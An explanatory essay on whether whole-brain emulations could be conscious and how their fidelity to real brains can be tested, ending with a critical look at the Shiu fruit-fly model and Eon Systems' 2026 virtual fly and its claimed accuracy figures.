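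Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, compare consciousness with mass. A simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer, because the computer doesn't have the star's mass. Searle's storm example is similar, but unlike Searle, Tononi and Koch have a theory of which physical property is missing. They also accept that the computer itself is as real as a brain. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether a computer might have some consciousness of its own because of its physical make-up. If it does, that consciousness would belong to the hardware and be unrelated to the person whose brain the software copies.

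### Which units count?

A defender of emulation can reply that we should look for the right pattern of cause and effect among the emulated neurons, where it seems to be present, rather than among the logic gates.

Marshall and colleagues explain that IIT allows a macro unit to consist of many smaller units and take many ticks to change state. But the macro unit must itself be integrated, so that nobody can build a unified whole from parts that have no unity. The bits that store an emulated neuron's voltage sit side by side in memory without acting on one another, and the circuits that update them also update every other neuron, so they don't appear to qualify as a macro unit.

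The exclusion postulate is a further obstacle because it allows a conscious system only one set of units at only one scale, the one with the highest φs. Even if a brain-like pattern existed among the large units, it wouldn't count as conscious if smaller units within it had a higher φs.

Kanai and Ma accept Findlay and colleagues' result as an objection to what they call naive computationalism, the view that having the same functions is enough for consciousness. They also allow that integrated cause-effect power may be among the internal structures that matter. If it is, the computer doesn't realise the brain's organisation and Kanai and Ma's preservation theorem doesn't apply to it, so they can agree with all of Findlay and colleagues' calculations.

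Kanai and Ma's test differs from IIT on which states belong to the machine. The stored voltage of an emulated neuron easily passes their test for a real difference within the machine, because changing it makes the emulated neighbours respond as the real ones would. The test doesn't require the bits to be integrated with one another, and it allows several neurons to share a processor. It also doesn't treat one scale as excluding the others. Anyone who uses it to argue that an emulation on a digital computer is conscious therefore has to reject IIT's exclusion postulate, or at least its application to scales.

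There are decent grounds for rejecting the exclusion postulate. It starts from the observation that an experience contains what it contains and nothing more. Marshall and colleagues get from there to a single set of physical units by adding a principle of "maximal existence", which holds that among competing candidates, only the one that exists most actually exists. But someone could agree that their visual field has definite contents and still believe that neurons and brain regions both have real causal powers. The principle also has an odd consequence. If surgeons linked two people's brains, each of which scored 10 alone, both people would keep their separate experiences if the pair scored 9.9 but lose them if it scored 10.1.

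Kanai and Ma offer no rule for choosing a scale, whereas IIT's supporters use exclusion. Without exclusion, a brain might contain many overlapping conscious systems, one for each way of grouping its parts, and it would be hard to say which one is the person.

Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects to what IIT implies in other cases. A Reed–Solomon decoder is a simple circuit that corrects errors in stored data, and IIT seems to imply that a big enough one would be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi replied by defending "the conscious grid", accepting that a simple regular lattice of units can be conscious. His position is consistent, but it leaves little common ground with anyone who thinks a theory should get the obviously unconscious cases right. Critics also use the unfolding argument to question how any experiment could support a theory under which systems that behave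 identically can differ in consciousness.

Under IIT, a brain emulation could be conscious if its hardware had a suitable architecture. *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi and Koch accept that a neuromorphic device (one with brain-like connections and dynamics) could be conscious, but deny this of an emulation on a conventional computer. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* calls the theory potentially very liberal, since engineers could build machines with as much consciousness as they liked. Chalmers's robot, which has a separate chip for each neuron, is a much better candidate for consciousness than a program on one processor. It might still not be conscious if each chip were a stored-program computer, because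 the chips would not be integrated units.

### Does a mind have to be alive?

Unlike IIT, biological naturalism restricts consciousness to living systems. Seth (2025) defends this view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, adding that not all living systems are conscious.

Seth thinks the brain perceives by predicting, continually guessing what is causing its signals and correcting the guesses. Many of these signals come from inside the body, and the brain predicts them to control the body's state, since an animal dies if its temperature or blood sugar drifts too far. Seth thinks that emotion and the basic feeling of being a living body come from this regulation. The regulation extends to individual cells, each of which must keep using energy to rebuild itself. A cell makes the membrane and enzymes that in turn keep making the cell, a process biologists call autopoiesis.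 On this view, the mind's program can't be cleanly separated from the material in the brain that runs it.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) gives a thermodynamic version of the idea. It argues that a system has causal powers of its own only if its substrate sustains them against dissipation, the tendency of ordered things to run down. A conventional computer doesn't do this for itself. Both IIT and functionalism also treat what a system *would* do if disturbed as important. The paper adds that noise constantly disturbs a physical substrate and so tests its responses, whereas a digital machine suppresses noise and leaves most of its possible responses untested. But noise tests only the responses to small disturbances, and many of a brain's possible responses, such as its response to a smell it never encounters, also go untested.

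The best evidence for biological naturalism is that every system we know to be conscious is alive. This evidence is weak, because all those systems also have neurons and a common ancestry, and nobody can tell from such a sample which shared feature is responsible for consciousness. Anaesthesia removes consciousness while the neurons stay alive, so metabolism isn't sufficient for consciousness, but Seth never claimed that it was. No experiment on a living brain can show whether metabolism is necessary.

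A functionalist can also include the body in the emulation. If modellers include blood sugar, the emulated neurons will falter when the emulated sugar runs out, so something does depend on regulating it. The biological naturalist answers that the computer is unaffected and would keep running if every emulated cell died. That is true, but it isn't obvious why the computer's survival should matter to what the emulated mind experiences. If two robots ran the same emulation, but one was plugged into the mains and the other had to find its own fuel or lose its memory, few people would expect only the second to feel hungry.

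Seth's requirement is stricter than having to find fuel. A robot with a low battery needs fuel too, but it doesn't make its own parts. A machine that met the requirement would need to be something like artificial life, perhaps with synthetic cells. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, observes that it would have to be very different from today's AI.

### Computing in the way that brains do

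Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru (2025) defend biological computationalism, a position between Seth's and the functionalist's. They agree that the brain computes and that this matters for consciousness, but think it computes in a way no digital machine does. Brains mix discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and a limited energy supply shapes how they work. Their scales are also inseparable, because ion channels, the branches of a neuron, local circuits and activity across the whole brain all influence one another. Milinkovic and Aru argue that a change to the brain's physical machinery is therefore itself a change to the computation, whereas a computer can run the same program on a different chip.

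The lack of scale separation would make a faithful emulation harder to build, but a *perfect* emulation by definition includes whatever matters at every scale. To deny that it is conscious, Milinkovic and Aru also need to claim that the computation must happen in continuous physical processes, not in a numerical description of them.

A program that works in discrete steps can closely match a neuron's smooth changes in voltage. Suppose the voltage decays towards rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. After 20 milliseconds, it is at 36.8 per cent of its starting value. A program that reduces the voltage by 0.5 per cent every 0.1 milliseconds gives 0.995²⁰⁰, or 36.7 per cent, and smaller steps would bring it closer. Real neurons vary by more than this tenth of a percentage point, and nobody would expect so small a difference to extinguish an experience. The objection therefore has to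 be to discrete steps themselves, however small, rather than to inaccuracy, and its defenders need to explain why a smooth change supports experience when an indistinguishable series of tiny jumps doesn't.

Milinkovic and Aru allow that a new kind of machine could be conscious without being carbon-based, if its computation couldn't be separated from its physical dynamics.

### Is computation only somebody's description?

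The positions so far grant that a computer really computes. Alexander Lerchner denies this in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that physics contains continuous processes and no symbols. A voltage can be a 0 or a 1 only after someone, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker, has divided the range of voltages and given each part a meaning. Since computation needs a mapmaker who already has experiences, he concludes that it can't be what produces experience.

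Searle argued that which program the brain runs depends on who describes it, and Putnam's rock argument raised a similar worry. Lerchner's version has a clearer target. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), he attacks the thesis that sufficiently sophisticated computation in an artificial system can amount to consciousness, not computational theories of how biological brains think.

Lerchner is partly right, because which function a logic gate computes does depend on an observer. A gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes AND if "high" means 1. If "high" means 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing inside the gate determines which reading is correct.

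But the functionalist doesn't need the observer's labels. Under either reading, two high inputs give a high output and any other combination gives a low one. The division between high and low isn't arbitrary, because the gate responds in the same way to all the voltages in each range. These facts about the circuit don't depend on anyone interpreting it, and they are all that Kanai and Ma's realisation relation requires.

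*From Maps to Metabolism* considers a similar reply from mechanistic computationalists, who tie computation to a system's working parts. It answers that "constrained abstraction is still abstraction", and that someone must still choose which physical systems belong to the same class. This answer seems to confuse defining a class with belonging to it. A mapmaker chooses to draw a contour line at 200 metres, but the ground along it was already at that height before she drew it.

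The argument still raises the question of which similarities matter for consciousness. A brain and a computer are alike in some respects and different in others, and an observer's decision to group them together is not evidence that both are conscious. This is a fair challenge to premise 1, but it doesn't refute it. Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. He thinks an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program.

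### A machine with no room for consciousness

Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, try to reach a verdict without choosing a theory of consciousness. They prove a "no-go theorem", physicists' term for a proof that something is impossible under certain assumptions.

Their main assumption is that consciousness is dynamically relevant, meaning that it changes how a system's states develop over time. In their example, a heavy box in a car's boot is relevant to the car's motion because it changes how the car corners, while the colour of the seats is not. They suggest that consciousness should be dynamically relevant if it gave our ancestors any advantage, or if our reports about it are to be of any use to science, but they don't claim to have established that it is.

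The informal argument has three premises:

1. Manufacturers design and test processors so that nothing can change the computation the specification prescribes.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something does change the system's computation.
3. AI systems run on such processors.

If consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems aren't conscious. An emulation on ordinary chips wouldn't be conscious either, however faithful.

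Premise 2 looks too strong, because consciousness might nudge some electrons without altering a single bit. The formal proof covers this case. Kleiner and Ludwig compare the actual course of a system's states with the course that a reference theory, such as quantum theory, predicts without mentioning consciousness. Dynamical relevance at that level means that

system is conscious → actual course ≠ predicted course

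Engineers design a chip to carry out the specified computation when its electrons simply obey quantum theory. Kleiner and Ludwig also assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. If the system with the nudged electrons were conscious, then a system whose electrons simply obeyed quantum theory would be conscious too, because it would carry out the same computation. But if consciousness is dynamically relevant, no conscious system simply obeys quantum theory. This contradiction shows that the system with the nudged electrons wasn't conscious.

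The proof is valid, and Kleiner and Ludwig answer several objections to what it assumes. No chip is perfect, but they expect a chip's errors to be random and the effects of consciousness to be systematic. The theorem doesn't rule out consciousness in deterministic systems as such, because its conclusion depends on a system being forced to obey a formal scheme that takes no account of consciousness. If a chip made random choices, consciousness could influence individual choices but not the overall odds, and they think that is probably too little influence. Quantum computers might allow more if consciousness had something to do with measurement.

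Three other difficulties seem more serious. The first is that IIT and biological naturalism reject the assumption that an AI system's consciousness depends only on its computation. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what electrons do can deny this assumption, and the harder half of the proof then fails.

Premise 1 also goes beyond what testing can show. Manufacturers have tested chips on programs that presumably weren't conscious, so if consciousness affects how a chip behaves, those tests would not have detected it. Chips are designed to tolerate small variations in voltage and would tolerate a similarly small effect from consciousness, but nobody knows how large that effect would be.

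The biggest problem with dynamical relevance is that it is such a strong requirement. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that their reference theories agree wherever they overlap, and they prove that if consciousness is relevant with respect to one of them, it is relevant with respect to every lower-level theory, including quantum theory. Conscious brains would then have to depart from what ordinary physics predicts. Neither evolution nor psychology requires such a departure. If consciousness is a process in which the brain shares information among its parts, it can help an animal survive and cause it to report what it sees while every particle obeys the usual laws. Similarly, a heavy box in a car's boot changes how the car corners without breaking any law of physics, and a theory that tracked every atom would already include the box.

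The assumption is testable, at least on the strong reading, because an emulation based on ordinary physics ought to behave incorrectly. If modellers discovered the law governing that influence and programmed it in, the emulation would behave correctly, but the theorem implies it would still be unconscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig don't apply the theorem to biological tissue, because tissue isn't manufactured to meet a specification. They suggest that anyone who wants a machine to benefit from consciousness should consider theories of consciousness when designing its hardware.

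### Duplicating the brain with other materials

Most of these critics would accept a machine that was physically more like a brain. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* is an attempt to specify how much more. In the paper, "simulation" is a broad term that covers even a perfect emulation on a digital computer.

The account starts from scientific models. A model has a mathematical structure, an interpretation that links its variables to measurable properties, and an interpretation that links its rules to causal processes. The paper's example is a model of forest fires. The forest is a grid of cells, in which 0 means empty ground, 1 an unburned tree and 2 a burning tree. At each step a burning tree becomes empty ground, a tree next to a burning one catches fire, and everything else stays as it was. In a single row, a fire might go like this:

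| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 2 0 1 |
| 1 | 1 2 0 0 1 |
| 2 | 2 0 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 1 |

The gap saves the last tree. The same numbers could also describe an infection that spreads between neighbours and leaves them immune, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which they describe.

A computer simulates the fire if its measurable properties, such as the voltages in its memory, map onto the model's states. A duplicate must also have the properties that the model's variables represent, so it must contain trees that are burning or not burning. And its states must change through the processes that the model's rules represent, so the fire must spread because heat passes from tree to tree. No computer would meet these two further conditions, though another forest would.

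A duplicate needn't be a perfect copy. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts a total artificial heart as a duplicate of a heart because it shares the causal powers that matter for a heart's job. This criterion is more precise than Searle's demand for the brain's causal powers, which might be read as requiring all of them.

The same test separates digital from analogue brain-like chips. When a digital processor models a neuron at −65 millivolts, it stores a pattern of bits, none of which is at −65 millivolts. An analogue chip can use a real voltage that rises and falls as charge flows. Its synapses can be memristors, components whose conductivity changes with the current that passes through them, much as a synapse changes with use. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* concludes that analogue hardware with memristors is a candidate for duplicating neural structures, relative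 to simple models of neural computation. Not all neuromorphic systems are analogue, however. SpiNNaker2, a large neuromorphic system, runs up to 10 million hardware "neurons" on digital processors.

The restriction to simple models matters because a memristor duplicates a synapse if the model includes only the change in the synapse's strength with activity, but merely simulates it if the model includes neurotransmitters and receptors. The paper leaves it to scientists to discover which causal powers are relevant to a given phenomenon. They can identify the powers relevant to pumping blood by experiment, but to do the same for consciousness they would first need to know which of their devices were conscious.

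Analogue hardware would satisfy only some critics. Because its neurons would be directly and physically connected, it would have a much better chance than a conventional computer of meeting IIT's requirements. It might also escape the no-go theorem if its makers didn't force it to follow an exact specification. It would not satisfy biological naturalists, because memristors, like transistors, are not alive.

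It would also give up much of what people want from an emulation. Kleiner and Ludwig note that brains may perform what Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, in which the program can't be separated from the particular hardware that runs it. Analogue chips tend to have a similar limitation, because no two are quite identical and settings that suit one may not suit another. Someone emulated on such a chip couldn't count on a backup working on a new chip when the old one wore out.

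## How can an emulation be checked against the brain it copies?

An emulation's fidelity is how closely its states, responses and behaviour match those of the original brain. Researchers can measure it without knowing whether the emulation feels anything. Outputs are the easiest thing to compare, but different machines can give the same outputs, as the counter and the flipping bit did. Another toy example, from Kanai and Ma, shows how an engineer could tell such machines apart.

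### Two bits and four rivals

The target machine has two internal parts, x and y, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and updates both parts at once:

next x = y, next y = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. The machine's output is x. Kanai and Ma compare it with four rivals:

- A recurrent copy has two registers (small memory cells) that follow the same rules. Each step overwrites the values from the step before.
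- An unfolded circuit has a new pair of parts for every step. The first pair sets the second, the second sets the third, and so on until the circuit runs out of parts.
- A lookup table stores the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs.
- A recording stores the outputs of one run and plays them back.

Suppose both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0.

| Step | x (the output) | y | Next input |
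|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | |

The target outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, and so do all four rivals. A different set of inputs exposes the recording. If the inputs are all 0, the target outputs only 0s, but the recording still plays 0, 0, 1, 0. No choice of inputs exposes the lookup table, or the unfolded circuit before it runs out of parts. (The table's size might give it away, since it needs about two million entries to cover 20 steps.)

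An engineer repeats the first run but forces y to 0 just after the first step. Both parts and the remaining inputs are then 0, so the target outputs 0, 0, 0, 0. The recurrent copy does the same when she forces its second register to 0. The lookup table contains nothing she could force. She could change one of its entries, but that would change the output for only one sequence of inputs.

The unfolded circuit passes this test because she can force the part that represents y at step 1, and the later parts then respond correctly. To tell the circuit apart from the target, she has to hold y at 0 for the rest of the run. With inputs of 1, 1, 0, holding y at 0 makes the target output 0, 0, 0, 0. Forcing only the step 1 part to 0 in the unfolded circuit gives 0, 0, 0, 1, because a different part represents y at step 2 and can still become 1. To get the target's result, she would have to force a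 separate part at every step.

Predicting how a brain would respond to a drug or an injury requires a model whose parts respond as the brain's parts would, though this match is unnecessary if only the outputs matter.

For the toy machine, eight tests cover every combination of state and input. Nobody could do the same for a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and even if each could only be on or off, they would have about 8 × 10^90 possible states. Researchers can only test a sample, so they need to choose tests that are likely to expose a wrong model.

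### Many circuits, one rhythm

Real circuits have the same problem as the toy rivals. One example is the lobster stomach circuit that Szücs and colleagues connected to an electronic neuron. This circuit produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire one after another. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder asked how precisely the circuit's properties must be set to produce this rhythm.

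The researchers used a simplified model with three neurons and seven synapses. Two of the neurons had five versions each and the third had six, which differed in their ion channels, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths. They simulated all 20.25 million possible circuits, made from 150 combinations of neurons and 135,000 combinations of synapses. About a fifth produced something like the pyloric rhythm, and roughly 450,000, or 2 per cent of the total, also matched real lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each cycle. Circuits with practically the same rhythm could have very different synapses and ion channels.

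A modeller who adjusts a circuit until it produces the right rhythm could therefore have found any of a huge number of wrong circuits. Such a mistake can stay hidden until something disturbs the circuit. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that always arrive together, and it fires whenever they raise its voltage by at least 5 millivolts. In the animal each input contributes 4 millivolts, but the modeller's fit gives them 6 and 2. The total is 8 in both cases, so the neuron and the model fire at the same times. If a researcher silences the second input in both, the real neuron's voltage rises by only 4 millivolts and it does not fire, while the model's rises by 6 and it does.

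### How much does a connectome settle?

A connectome would rule out many of these wrong circuits, because it shows which neurons connect and gives some idea of how strongly. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied how much circuits with the same connectome can still differ.

Researchers simulated a "teacher" network, which stands for the brain, and trained a "student" network to imitate it. The student is given all the teacher's connection strengths but has to learn the properties of individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. In a network of 300 neurons, the student would be given up to 90,000 connection strengths and, with two unknown properties per neuron, would have only 600 numbers left to learn.

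Even so, a student could learn to produce the teacher's output while its neurons behaved quite differently. The connectome alone often did little to determine neural activity. But when Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also trained the student on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, it could predict the activity of the unrecorded ones. A student without the connectome could match the recorded neurons and still get the others wrong.

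The number of recordings required depended mainly on how many independent patterns the teacher's activity contained, rather than on how many neurons it had. This is encouraging for emulation because nobody can record every neuron in a large brain, but the brain's activity may contain far fewer independent patterns than the brain has neurons.

The result also depends on favourable conditions. The teacher is a simple network, so the student starts with the right kind of equations. A modeller of a real brain has to guess the equations and may leave out chemical signals that the connectome doesn't show. The modeller also needs a connectome and recordings from the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare.

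### Predicting activity the model hasn't seen

The most straightforward test of a brain model is to fit it to some recordings and see how well it predicts others. ZAPBench, which Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, does this for the larval zebrafish, whose brain is small and transparent enough to image while the fish is alive. They recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours while it experienced nine conditions, such as flashes and moving dots. A model is given a short stretch of activity and must predict roughly the next 30 seconds for every neuron. The researchers kept one condition out of the training data to test whether models could handle a new one. They are also mapping the connectome of the same fish.

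A shared dataset makes it harder for modellers to choose only the comparisons that suit them. But a program can score well without being an emulation. The first entrants included general-purpose forecasting programs, which learned regularities in the activity without any data on how the neurons were connected. A test on undisturbed activity also can't distinguish the neuron with inputs of 4 and 4 from the one with 6 and 2.

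The recordings also miss fast changes in brain activity. They use calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow when they are active, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most such recordings of whole brains capture between 1 and 30 images a second. Neurons can fire much faster than that, so a model could get the timing of individual spikes wrong without scoring any lower.

The model shouldn't be expected to score perfectly, because a fish doesn't respond in exactly the same way to the same flash twice. The 2008 roadmap's looser standard requires only that the model's errors be no larger than the fish's own variation.

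### Disturbing the animal and the model

Researchers can get past the limits of passive recording by disturbing the brain and making the same change to the model. In optogenetics, they genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend using optogenetics systematically to build an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron's activity affects the others.

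To measure a fly's effectome, researchers would have to stimulate each of the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain. At one neuron per second, this would take about 39 hours, assuming they could record all the others at the same time. Stimulating every pair of neurons would take about 310 years. Pairs matter because a neuron might do nothing by itself but have a large effect when another neuron is active. Researchers could split the work among many flies, but the result would describe a typical fly rather than the one whose brain they scanned.

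To check an emulation of a particular individual, researchers must finish testing the original brain before they scan it, because the scan destroys it. They cannot go back if somebody later thinks of a better test. A careful team would therefore record many more responses than the modellers need, and withhold some of them until the emulation is running.

A third approach is to give the model a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. This can reveal errors that recordings from a motionless animal would miss, because the model's actions change what it senses next, and small errors can build up. But the body can hide errors, as *The digital sphinx* showed by making a simulated fly walk with a worm's connectome.

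### Tests with known answers

All these tests compare a model with an animal that researchers only partly understand. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed two ways to work with systems whose details are fully known.

One option is for researchers to build a reference model of a small piece of brain tissue in as much detail as possible. They would then leave out one kind of detail at a time and see when the model's behaviour changed. If averaging over individual ion channels made no difference, they could leave individual channels out of larger models. They could also disturb the reference model in any way and repeat each test as often as they liked.

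The other is to create artificial datasets. A team would invent a piece of tissue, generate the scans and recordings a laboratory would get from it, and give these to modellers without revealing the original. Because the team would know every connection and parameter, it could identify exactly what the modellers got wrong. It could also find out whether the mistakes came from the scan, the tracing of neurons or the fitting of parameters, which is hard to do with real tissue.

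These methods can show that a procedure fails, but not that it would work on a brain. If the reference model leaves out a chemical signal, a simpler model that also leaves it out will match it perfectly. Similarly, an artificial brain contains only the biology its makers knew about. So both methods are better as an inexpensive way to rule out poor techniques than as a way to approve a finished emulation.

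### How far researchers have got with small animals

Tests on living animals are currently most feasible in three species. Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the work up to September 2025.

| Animal | Map of the nervous system | Recording of live neurons | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About ten complete connectomes | Roughly 50 per cent of its neurons at once | Models with simulated bodies reproduce some basic behaviours |
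| Fruit fly | Complete connectomes of a female brain and of a male's whole central nervous system | Up to tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models predict some responses in feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged at the level of synapses, with reconstruction still under way | About 80 per cent of the brain | Models of particular circuits, such as those that control eye movements |

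No team had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once with each neuron distinguishable. Recordings lasted minutes or hours, and the microscope usually required the animal's head to be fixed in place. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of much larger brains to stay incomplete for the foreseeable future. The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain.

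They therefore recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can check the answer, and applying the results to larger brains. This seems sensible, but it adds the assumption that the results carry over between species, and a rule that works for a fly's neurons may not work for a mouse's. Researchers would have to test the rule on at least the parts of the mouse brain they can record.

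### A fly brain that runs on a laptop's worth of biology

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known whole-brain model. The model shows how much a connectome can predict, but also that a single accuracy figure can easily be misleading.

The model contains 127,400 neurons, all with the same electrical properties. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push its voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Modellers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The size of one neuron's effect on another depends on the number of synapses between them, and the first neuron's likely neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. Shiu and colleagues took almost all the values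 from earlier work and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse. By the model's equations, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act together to make a resting neuron fire.

Every simulated neuron is silent unless something stimulates it, so Shiu and colleagues switched on the neurons that detect sugar and looked at which others became active. They focused on MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats with. Moderate stimulation of the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

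They then tested the model against living flies, mostly by optogenetics. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding, although researchers had suspected that these neurons attracted flies to food. It also predicted that they would discourage feeding less effectively than bitter-sensing neurons when the sugar was strong. Both predictions were right. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of sensory neurons connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this. A researcher who only counted synapses would probably have expected both groups to do so.

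These are good tests because Shiu and colleagues changed something inside the animal and compared the effect with the model's prediction. In their largest experiment, they activated each of 106 types of neuron and watched whether the proboscis moved.

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis did not move |
|---|---|---|
| **Model predicted movement** | 10 | 1 |
| **Model predicted no movement** | 4 | 91 |

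The model was right 101 times out of 106, or 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates its success, because most neurons in the experiment didn't move the proboscis, and always answering "no" would have been right 92 times, or 87 per cent. The model still did much better than guessing, since it found 10 of the 14 types that did move the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test matched the experimental results. Without the 106 predictions from the large experiment, agreement falls to 84 per cent. Many of the predictions concern whether a neuron responds at all, or whether silencing it reduces feeding. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the model to get the firing rates right.

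The model's failures also help identify what it leaves out. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom probably works by inhibiting a second inhibitory neuron, which frees a third to fire. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, seems to use neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model omits. When the researchers disabled a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea, flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced altogether. Adjusting the model's existing parameters wouldn't fix either failure, because the model lacks the mechanisms involved.

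### Does the fly model count as an emulation?

The accuracy figures don't settle whether a model counts as an emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, judge separately. Their criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" cover seven features, each with a scale that starts at pure simulation. They also call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the target brain's neurons.

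| Feature | Pure simulation | Most detailed level | Shiu and colleagues' fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Artificial or random | Complete, verified connectome | Connectome of a real fly, with some errors |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | About 91 per cent of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including cells other than neurons | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons, otherwise identical |
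| Plasticity | None | Connections grow, change and disappear | None |
| Individual neurons | Not specified | Several compartments per neuron | A single point |
| Neuromodulation | None | Many interacting chemical systems | None |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster | Fast enough to represent individual spikes |

The fly model barely passes the 90 per cent threshold, and it is at the level of a pure simulation on plasticity and neuromodulation. So it can use a real fly's wiring to predict some effects of sugar, but it can't learn to avoid a smell, and hunger can't change how it responds to food.

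The scales are useful because they keep a model's strengths from hiding its weaknesses. If a model includes every neuron but no chemistry, a high rating for the first doesn't offset a low rating for the second. But a model that rates high on every scale can still be inaccurate, because a very detailed model with the wrong parameters could predict a fly's behaviour less well than a simple one.

### What controlled Eon's fly

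The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in March 2026 was Shiu and colleagues' brain model in a simulated body. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, announced the result on X and called it "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). In the accompanying video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and then eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post published two days later, explains how it worked. The virtual body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and runs in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program goes through the same loop:

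1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates how activity spreads through its neurons.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and turns it into commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

The commands are simple. DNa01 and DNa02 neurons control steering, and oDN1 neurons control forward speed. Other neurons start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. Software that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies then determines how the legs move. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

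The comparison is fair, but the walking software helped Eon's fly stay upright, much as a car stays on its wheels however badly someone steers it. In a real fly, over 1,000 descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, which turns them into leg movements. The connectome Eon used didn't include the nerve cord. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affected the body and how strongly events in the world affected the senses.

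Vision contributed even less. The team fed activity from a separate model of the fly's visual system into the brain model, but the technical post describes that activity as "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

### Where did 91 and 95 per cent come from?

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy". His co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross reported 95 per cent in an announcement that appears in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, but that figure was for the earlier brain model, which had no body.

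Both numbers match results from 2024. Shiu and colleagues reported 91 per cent agreement across their 164 predictions, and the 106-type experiment gives 95 per cent. Neither Andregg nor Wissner-Gross explains the calculation, but these are the likely sources. If so, the figures measure how often a brain model with no body correctly predicted the answers to a set of mostly yes-or-no questions about taste and grooming, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

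To put a number on how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches a real fly's, researchers would have to compare the two in the same situation. They could measure the path each takes to food, how long it pauses to groom, and what it does when dust and sugar arrive together. Eon's technical post reports no such comparison.

Even a close match in behaviour wouldn't show how much the brain model had contributed. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly controlled by an artificial neural network trained on real flies' movements, which walks and flies realistically without needing a connectome. A test of behaviour alone could therefore rank Janelia's fly above Eon's, although Eon's reproduces far more of a real fly's brain.

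### What the critics wanted to see

The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body like this could make even a random signal generator look like a fly. The foundation adds that the environment was too easy. If the fly meets dust, a smell and food in turn, and each calls for one obvious action, the video can't show whether the brain model chose between alternatives.

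The foundation also points out that the glowing brain activity in the video came from the separate visual model, not the model steering the body. The visual model's makers took a template from many repeated pieces of the fly's visual circuit and trained it to perform a task, so the model doesn't describe a particular fly either.

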